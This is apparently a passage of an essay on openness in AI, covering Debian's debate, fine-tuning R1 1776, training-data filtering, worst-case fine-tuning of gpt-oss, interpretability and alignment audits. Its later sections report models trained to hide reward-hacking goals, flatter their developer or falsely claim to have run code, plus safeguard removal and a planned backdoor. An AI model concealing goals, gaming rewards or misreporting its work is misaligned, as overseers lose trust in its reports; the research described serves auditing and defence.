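The proposal acknowledged that almost no useful existing model could enter main. Users would have to download most models from elsewhere, though Debian's text noted that they already do. It also described a paradox. The first free software developers could write programs such as Emacs and then define their work as free, but most developers who now want to define free AI cannot afford to train a competitive model.

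Some developers were more concerned about programs that Debian already distributed. If a photo manager relied on a face-recognition model without free training data, its maintainer might have to remove the feature or make the program fetch the model from another website. One developer had worried about software for typing Japanese. Zhou's unofficial policy had put that software on an allowlist as something other than an AI model, but the resolution did not mention the list, according to a message in the debate.

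Allbery had described GNU Backgammon's weights as having no source, but Zacchiroli found that the training program was apparently available under the GPL and that the training data was apparently available without a license. Both thought the data was probably not subject to copyright. Debian might therefore have been able to keep the program under a strict rule, but only after someone had investigated its history, and Debian has tens of thousands of packages.

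Other developers wanted different options on the ballot. Hartman proposed his rule on weights, and Mahinovs suggested that Debian endorse the Open Source AI Definition. Thorsten Glaser drafted a stricter *Counter-Proposal* (2025), and Hartman said his own reasoning was incompatible with Glaser's view of copyright and ethics.

Zhou withdrew his proposal in early May, before any vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) explained that the community was "underprepared" and that people who disagreed with him had had too little time to write alternatives. He also wanted to scan the whole archive to find which packages the rule would affect. In the meantime, he planned to plant a back door in a small neural network, using only a Raspberry Pi and software from main, and to ask for a repair from people who considered weights the preferred form. Hartman withdrew his option on May 8, noting that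 it had too few seconders. Allbery thought that he and others had considered the question less thoroughly than they had believed.

The question was still open that November, when Pappacoda, one of the eight seconders, told a conference that Debian could not retrain current language models but should not assume this would always be true. The llm.c project had trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in 20 minutes. The obstacle was the size of the training data, because the original collection took up 40 gigabytes and Debian's largest package took up only one. TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training small models, takes up about two gigabytes.

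Glaser resubmitted his counter-proposal in February 2026, in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Debian's developers voted on AI that August, but all eight options were about whether contributors should use language models in their work for the project. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits such use, and it sets no rule on whether a model can enter main without its training data.

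## What can be changed with weights alone, and whether it should be

The FSF's speakers believed that only retraining could remove a bias from a model. In the Debian debate, Hartman believed that people who wanted to change a model's behavior would start from its weights even if they had the training data. Experiments on open-weight models now offer some evidence on both views, and also show why some people would prefer models to be harder for users to change.

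### Three ways to change the weights

Full fine-tuning trains the model on new examples with the same update rule as the original training, and it can change every weight. The main obstacle is memory. Common training methods store several extra numbers for each weight, so fine-tuning a whole model takes far more hardware than running it.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large tables called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

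W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, together they hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. BA has the same shape as W, so it can alter every entry, though not each one independently. Replacing the 8 with a larger number allows more complicated changes but takes more memory. Users can share B and A as a small file, or add BA to W permanently.

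Direct editing replaces most of the training with a calculation. Suppose that a matrix turns a certain input k into Wk, and an editor wants it to produce v instead. This correction does it:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row. If W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), it turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 0). To change that output to (5, 0), the formula adds 3 to the top left weight and leaves the other three alone. The input (0, 1) still gives (1, 3), but (1, 1) now gives (6, 3) instead of (3, 3) because it overlaps with (1, 0). Related ideas tend to overlap in this way inside a language model, so an edit to one fact may disturb others. The editor must also find the k and v that correspond to the fact, which is usually the hard part.

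None of these methods requires the original training data. They do require new examples, or a good idea of which weights to change.

### R1 1776

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1. The original model avoids subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which can affect even users with no particular interest in politics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of someone who asks how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

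Some of R1's censorship comes from filters on DeepSeek's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers in the company's app. Anyone who runs the weights at home avoids these filters, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). But Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that the downloaded weights produce censored answers too. They collected questions on sensitive subjects from Twitter, Reddit and another language model, removed any that other companies' models flagged as harmful, and kept about 10,000 that R1 would not answer properly. R1 refused outright to answer fewer than 3% of these. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. Perplexity therefore had to change what the model asserted as well as whether it answered.

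*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity did this. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognize text about those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, excluding any with personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and answers. Perplexity did this without DeepSeek's training data.

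For its main test, Perplexity used about 1,000 prompts on frequently censored topics and had people and AI models judge the answers. The judges rated about 85% of the original model's answers as censored and none of R1 1776's. R1 1776 did about as well as the original on four tests of language and mathematics. The largest reported drop was on a set of competition problems, from 80.96% to 79.8%. *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, concludes that the change "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

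China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, tried Perplexity's free version that March and found more of the old behavior. The model handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but its answers in Chinese were largely the same as before. Asked in Chinese about Taiwan, it still replied that the island had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Perplexity had described its test prompts as multilingual, so either the prompts didn't cover these questions or the model people were using differed from the one Perplexity had tested.

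The second explanation was at least partly right. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. At full precision, it answered questions on every politically sensitive topic they checked. When they rounded its weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running a rounded version. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025, about a month after China Media Project published its tests. Nobody has shown that rounding caused the difference between English and Chinese.

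Rounding could undo fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the rounded format allows only multiples of 0.1, the weight goes back to 0.5. Real formats are much finer, but rounding can still erase small changes spread over many weights. The Hugging Face page for the full-size R1 1776 lists 12 rounded versions, and Perplexity's results may no longer apply to them.

The smaller model was also a favorable case for fine-tuning. DeepSeek had made its 70-billion-weight R1 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, and Rager and colleagues found that Llama answered the political questions that DeepSeek's version refused. DeepSeek's fine-tuning had introduced the censorship, and Perplexity removed it with further fine-tuning. A bias that a model learns from billions of ordinary documents might be harder to remove.

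Other developers have tried editing the weights directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes one approach that identifies the weights most associated with R1's censorship and removes them. The developers reported that the model then answered political questions without refusing and did nearly as well as before on standard tests. The paper concludes that the censorship is more than a thin mask over a neutral model but not permanent, which fits Perplexity's experience.

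The right to change a model also does little good if nobody uses it. When China Media Project tested R1 on a trial service that Nvidia offered to businesses, it found no sign that Nvidia had altered the model, which called Taiwan's unification with China unstoppable. Nvidia described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" in its product information and left customers to adapt the model. Few of them were likely to assemble 40,000 examples to do so. Most users depend on someone like Perplexity to make a change and share it, so freedom 3 matters even to people who never fine-tune a model.

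### Removing knowledge before training

Perplexity wanted R1 to give information that was already in its weights. Removing information from the weights is harder. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A little more fine-tuning on a related task can bring them back. Developers have proposed many methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that people can undo their effects and that the methods often damage other abilities.

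O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried removing the material before training. They chose knowledge related to biological threats and measured it with a public set of multiple-choice questions, which cover neighboring subjects but are not dangerous themselves. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data. They used all the data for one model and filtered out the suspect documents for the others.

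The filter first searched every document for terms on a list and passed the roughly 91% that contained fewer than two of them. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

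Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. To measure ignorance more accurately, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and wrote a second test in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

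The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, often sooner. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. The table compares filtering with one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which uses LoRA to scramble a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text.

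| What the researchers did | Model trained on filtered data | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions directly | Knew little | Knew little |
| Fine-tuned it on hazardous text | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Quickly regained the knowledge |
| Supplied the answer in the prompt | Used it | Mostly failed to use it |
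| Fine-tuned it and supplied the answer | Used it | Used it |

The third row matters most to ordinary users because nobody in that case was trying to restore the removed knowledge. A company that removes unwanted knowledge from a model and then fine-tunes it on its own documents may bring the knowledge back without noticing.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, could not hold a conversation and did worse than comparable open models. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think getting good data would be the bigger obstacle. The public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

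The researchers also had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, and mixed the results into the training data. They expected this to confuse the trained model further, but it gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Whether users need to retrain

If the FSF's speakers meant that fine-tuning cannot remove any bias, R1 1776 is a counterexample. At full precision, fine-tuning removed refusals that had affected most sensitive questions, with little loss elsewhere. But China Media Project's tests in Chinese support a weaker claim, that fine-tuning can leave parts of a bias where the people doing it forgot to look.

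The experiment on filtering supports the FSF better, though it is about knowledge and not bias. Removing documents before training had an effect that the researchers could not match by modifying finished weights, and only someone with the training data can remove them. R1 evidently contained information about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, so Perplexity only had to get the model to produce it. If DeepSeek had filtered the protests out of the training data, Perplexity would have had to add that history through further training and find out what else was missing.

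The missing data can also hinder legitimate users. A vaccine researcher might download a model trained on filtered data and want it to know virology. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use papers pasted into the prompt, but the researcher could fine-tune for a long time without giving the model the same knowledge. With the training data and code, the researcher could add the papers and retrain, if somebody paid for it. This is a better example for the FSF than bias, because the user clearly cannot do this well with the weights alone.

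It is unclear whether retraining works better for bias. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two research groups that filtered toxic text out of training data. After further safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, which a filter can catch, while a general tendency such as rudeness requires no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text. Prejudice in a hiring model seems more like a tendency, so even a user with all the training data might not know what to delete.

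Political bias can come from either source. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* of Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public training data set. The researchers also found that Claude and several of OpenAI's models reproduced distinctive phrases from such media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably did not mean to teach their models these phrases. A filter could remove the articles, but not necessarily every web page that repeats their framing.

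A fairer test would take one model with a known bias, remove the bias once by fine-tuning and once by retraining on changed data, and compare the results in several languages. None of these studies did that, but it could be done with a small, fully open model such as OLMo. Until then, the FSF has good evidence that retraining lets users do something fine-tuning doesn't, but little evidence that they need to retrain a model to remove a bias.

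### Removing safeguards

A user who can train a model to discuss Tiananmen Square can also train it to help with requests it rightly refused. Freedom 1 covers both changes, and freedom 3 lets the user publish the result. Versions of Ergo without its safeguards were circulating a day after Amazon released it. O'Brien and colleagues call such modification the defining challenge of making open-weight models safe.

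A developer cannot take back weights it has released, whereas a company that hosts a model can add a filter, block an account or shut the model off everywhere. O'Brien and colleagues quote a warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it. In free software this permanence is deliberate, since users would not control a program that its developer could withdraw, but it is harder to defend if the program gives someone substantial help in killing people.

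How serious the danger is depends on what the model can do after someone modifies it. OpenAI studied this before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. Besides removing refusals, they trained it to perform better at the tasks and, in biology, to use a web browser.

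The modified gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for danger in both fields. The modified model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. An internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the threshold. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

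OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested the model that an attacker could make, which is more informative than testing the one it planned to publish. Its comparison with existing models is less reassuring as a general rule. If each developer may release anything only slightly more capable than what is already available, small steps can lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Comparison with closed models also gives limited reassurance, because open-weight models tended to trail them by only six to twelve months, as O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025. OpenAI's finding therefore applies to gpt-oss and not to the stronger open-weight models that followed it.

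By late 2026, attackers were using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with automated hacking tools that security testers had built to probe their clients' defenses. The NCSC said this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

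The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were, at least for now, noisy and easy to detect. This harm is serious but familiar, and far from the catastrophe that would justify keeping every capable model closed. The NCSC did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones, so we cannot tell from its account how many attacks a ban on open weights would have stopped. It also did not say that the attackers had modified the models. Some may have run them as released, and taking away the right to modify would not have stopped those attacks.

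### Replies to the safety objection

Supporters of open weights can point out that removing a safeguard and removing censorship are technically the same. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global" censorship, which is found in all the major models, from "local" censorship, which is specific to one developer. They needed the distinction because an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects mixed the two. OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of the prompts, often because the request was harmful regardless of the country it mentioned.

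The distinction is useful for research, but it depends on what other companies refuse, and those companies could all be wrong. Nothing in the weights distinguishes a protective refusal from a political one. A developer who found a way to make refusals permanent could use it for either, so a technique that stopped people from misusing gpt-oss might also have stopped Perplexity from repairing R1. This is a drawback of safeguards that users cannot remove, but it does not show that every safeguard is censorship.

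Filtering dangerous information out of the training data makes a model safer to release without forbidding anyone to modify it, and this protection doesn't depend on people obeying the license. Filtering does not help much when the information is easy to find, because someone can look it up and put it in the prompt. It also seems poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because most of the skills that help an attacker also help a programmer.

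Stallman argues that the law should punish people who misuse ordinary software. That works reasonably well for fraud, where the police can often find the culprit and a court can order compensation, but badly for attackers in countries that will not extradite them and for harm too large for any punishment to repair.

In the FSF's September 2026 comment on kill switches, Greg Farough objected to giving model providers centralized power over people's computing. Hall reports that he also urged California to put the individual user's freedom and dignity first.

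His objection makes sense for hosted models, because a provider with a switch could cut off a hospital or a newspaper as easily as a criminal. It doesn't address the difficulty with open weights, which is that a switch wouldn't stop an attacker's copy. People who run a model on their own computers can already stop it, so a switch for the user adds nothing. A switch for the developer would have to work over the internet, and a free software distribution would treat that as a back door and remove it.

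### Openness and the decision to release

A model's openness depends on what its users receive and what they may do with it, but whether a developer should release it depends on what people are likely to do with it, how bad the results could be and what they could do without it. A fully open model under a free license could pass the FSF's test and still be too dangerous to publish. Its developer would then be right to keep it closed, but should not call the closed version free. The FSF could agree without changing its definition, just as it has accepted that a developer may have good reasons to withhold private medical data.

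A license is a poor place to settle whether a model should be released. If the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, a ban on removing them, like Meta's for Llama 4, is too weak. If it would not be dangerous, the ban takes away a freedom for little benefit. Testing a maliciously modified version before release, as OpenAI did, addresses the danger while the developer can still act on it.

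The safety objection also applies mainly to the weights. Once a company has published them, an attacker can fine-tune the model without knowing what was in its training data, so keeping ordinary web pages and books secret offers little protection. Hazardous documents are an exception, because an attacker could use them directly for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but held back their filtered pretraining data out of caution. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss supported releasing the weights, and the risk of malicious fine-tuning gives the company little reason to withhold the non-hazardous training data.

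## What can be learned from weights and from training data

Freedom 1 covers both studying a program and changing it. With ordinary software, a programmer does both, reading the source to find out what to edit. But developers can change a language model's behavior without studying what caused it. Perplexity, for example, changed R1's answers about Taiwan without having to work out how the weights produced the old ones. Whether people need the training data to study a model depends on what they want to find out.

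### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot understand systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or government may keep the system secret. People may lack the technical skill to make sense of it. Finally, because of how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate, even an expert with all the files may not be able to follow a decision.

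Publishing the source removes only the secrecy. That would have been enough for the Xerox printer, since the lab's programmers could read code. If a bank published its loan-scoring model, a refused applicant probably couldn't read it, and an expert she hired would face millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Inspecting a model takes tools and expertise as well as the files. Publication still matters, because outsiders can't develop those tools or that expertise for a model they can't get.

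### What the weights show

Users can learn a good deal about a model by changing a prompt and comparing the responses, even if they can only reach the model through a paid service. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with an AI agent that looked for odd behavior in a model's responses, guessed at the cause, and edited the prompt to test the guess, collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, the agent concluded that the names of some parameters had misled a model into a coding error. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can check this by renaming the parameters and seeing whether the model still makes the error.

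Researchers can repeat such a test only if the model stays the same, and a hosted model may change while downloaded weights do not. Rager and colleagues could connect the refusals in R1 1776 to rounding because they could run the same model at both precisions.

Weights also let researchers study how a model computes its output. As a model processes a prompt, its units produce intermediate results called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with each prompt, and paid services normally don't disclose them. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that tend to occur with one subject, such as Texas. They can then use circuit tracing, which *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as identifying which features contributed to an output and how they affected each other.

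Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to the feature that makes a model answer "Austin". A feature for capital cities has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to the same "Austin" feature. Their contributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which add up to 2.3. If a researcher sets the Texas activation to zero, the total falls to 0.8 and "Austin" should become less likely. A real model has far more features, in many layers, so their contributions form a large graph.

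In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) applied circuit tracing to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. One of their prompts was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. To tell which, a researcher has to sort the features in the attribution graph into meaningful groups, which can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu had another language model do the sorting for about five cents.

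They tried 100 prompts of this kind, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the method found a group of features for the intermediate place. In two of the other three, the features were there but the method had missed them. Switching the group off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made that answer more likely. Gemma therefore seems to use the intermediate step, at least in part.

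This finding about how the model works required none of Gemma's training data. But the model is tiny by current standards (Amazon's Ergo has hundreds of times as many weights), and the questions were easy. When Patel and colleagues studied arithmetic, their labels were too coarse to capture steps that other researchers had already found. They also produced graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most promising, and judged two of those interesting. Arora and colleagues applied a similar method to a somewhat larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

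Reading activations without changing them has been less informative. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Agents that could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. The tools' output usually included both the suspected cause and the behavior, but these were already visible in the conversation, and the output rarely explained how one led to the other. Most of the behaviors were simple, so the tools may do better on complicated ones. Until someone shows this, the researchers would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. Patel's experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the activations and measured the effect. Changing activations also requires the weights.

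### What only the training data show

Developers advertise models by their scores on standard tests. If the questions were in the training data, a model may score well by recalling the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, looked for this contamination in 24 tests. They split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and searched large collections of text for each string:

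η = strings found in the collection / strings in the question

They counted a question as clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. For example, if a question has 40 strings and 34 turn up, η is 34/40 = 85% and the question is dirty. Contamination in web crawls reached 40% for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Developers take much of their training data from such crawls, so a model may have been trained on these questions, but finding out whether it was requires searching its own training data.

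In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could search Olmo 3's training data for test questions because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had published it. They found at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in data for one of the last stages of training. Ai2, which reports results on ZebraLogic, had tried to filter out test questions and has since corrected the error. Outsiders can't look for the same mistake in gpt-oss or Ergo, so a fully open model may appear less reliable than its rivals only because people can find its mistakes.

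The researchers also searched all the data from the later stages of training, and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, for problems that were the same in substance but worded differently. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one such counterpart, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single published filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the counterparts.

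To test whether such contamination affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at about the rate they had estimated for real data (4 in 10,000). Scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. This shows how much contamination could inflate a score. Olmo's own MuSR score may still be sound, because they had found no MuSR questions in the parts of its data that they searched.

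With only the weights, a researcher who already has a text can often check whether a model memorized it. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with the weights can multiply the probabilities it gives to a passage's tokens to get the chance that it will reproduce the passage. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, that chance is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. If it gives each of them 0.5, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

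*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the opening words were enough to extract almost the entire text. The researchers discovered this by testing the weights, even though Meta kept its training data secret.

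A model that can't recite a book may still have been trained on it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell from a model alone whether a text was in its training data. A single text is a tiny part of the data and may leave only a faint trace, and a text that was never in the data may overlap heavily with others that were. A novelist can therefore sometimes get strong evidence from the weights that a company used her book, but she can hardly rule it out. If she had access to the training data, she could search it for a few of her sentences.

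### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

Ai2 has also built a tool that connects a model's answers to its training data. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) explain in *OLMoTrace*, it searches everything an OLMo model trained on, which for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch may not cut a word in half or continue past the end of a sentence, and the tool ignores any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
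2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens yields 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
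5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the user's prompt and the model's answer, and highlight the best matches most strongly.

All this takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length, because Ai2 has sorted the data in advance. The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the text "to be or not to be", the order is:

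```
be
be or not to be
not to be
or not to be
to be
to be or not to be
```

Both occurrences of "to be" are now next to each other. The tool can find them as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. Even with trillions of tokens, this takes only about 40 steps.

In one of Ai2's examples, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the phrase in the training data, and the user could open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. In another, the model solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation in data from the last stages of training. That line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. Longer answers usually match the training data in pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside*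 (2026) shows a short biography of Celine Dion that matches in several separate stretches, including one with her date of birth and another with her Eurovision victory.

Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. Many pages give the date of the Space Needle, and the model might have produced the same sentence without any particular one of them. OLMoTrace also misses text that has the same content in different words. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables broke up the matches, so OLMoTrace fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

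Matches can also fall mostly outside the part of an answer that a reader wants explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo 2. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision. Someone using these matches would have learned where some of the model's phrases came from, but not why it condemned an action.

Other methods try to estimate how much each training example influenced an answer. They need both the weights and the data, and they take a lot of computation. According to *Traceprop* (2026), most of them must process the whole training set once or twice more after training ends. *Traceprop* avoids this by recording the numbers it needs during training, but only the people who train the model can do that.

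Any company that has its full training data could offer a tool like OLMoTrace without publishing the data. OpenAI could do so for gpt-oss, though users would have to trust that the search covered everything.

### Whether anyone can read trillions of tokens

Publishing training data can be useful even when there is too much for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 25,000 years to read OLMo 2's training data without a break, but people can find what they want in it without reading it all, as they do on the web.

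Xu and colleagues made 46 terabytes of text searchable in 50 days with a single machine. Users can count how often a phrase occurs, or retrieve the documents that contain it, usually within seconds. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and also finds phrases with similar, extra or missing words. It found contaminated test questions that exact searches had missed.

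Counting how often a company's products and its competitors' products appear near words of praise in the training data could help an auditor find the planted advertisements that worried Allbery in the Debian debate. The auditor can use random samples to answer broader questions. If none of 300 randomly chosen documents is in Welsh, the auditor can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the collection is in Welsh.

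A sample of 300 documents will almost certainly miss a few hundred that someone has planted among billions, and a search will find them only if the auditor already suspects something and thinks of the right words. Auditors may need to find something suspicious in the model first, then look for its cause in the training data.

### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers can test what inspection achieves by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended, and trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

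Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it many times. The agents could talk to the model, use interpretability tools on its activations, and search its training data by meaning. One agent suspected from its interpretability results that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this by talking to the model.

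A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* concludes that the interpretability tools and the data search were both "key to winning". Someone auditing gpt-oss could use interpretability tools but could not search its training data. Both figures come from one model, and they may overstate the agents' ability because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game.

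AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and further training not to admit it. Half of the models learned their behavior from documents describing it, a method inspired by the March 2025 study, and half from sample conversations. An AI agent investigated each model and then made up to ten guesses. It could always use ordinary chat, and Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much various extra tools helped:

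| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues an answer that the agent has begun | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

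The three successful tools used a second language model to write a variety of prompts. None of them reads activations, so a company could in principle offer them through a paid service. They need more control over the text a model receives than many chat services give users, but anyone who runs the weights has that control.

One planted behavior was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions of the model. The tool worked because it brought out traces of the conversations the model had trained on. An auditor with the training data could have looked for those conversations directly. AuditBench did not include a tool for searching the data, so it didn't measure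 how much that would have helped. Ergo's license, which forbids using the model to reconstruct its training data, might prohibit some uses of these methods.

Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confessing. A better tool may improve these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new steering method that found between 83% and 91% of the behaviors in models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

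The right to change a model can also help people study it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, deliberately taught models bad behaviors while allowing only a small part of the trainable numbers to change. They reasoned that a model which already has a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. For each behavior they calculated:

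R = score after limited fine-tuning / score after full fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one. It requires no training data and no knowledge of what triggers the behavior, but the auditor must guess which behavior to test. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

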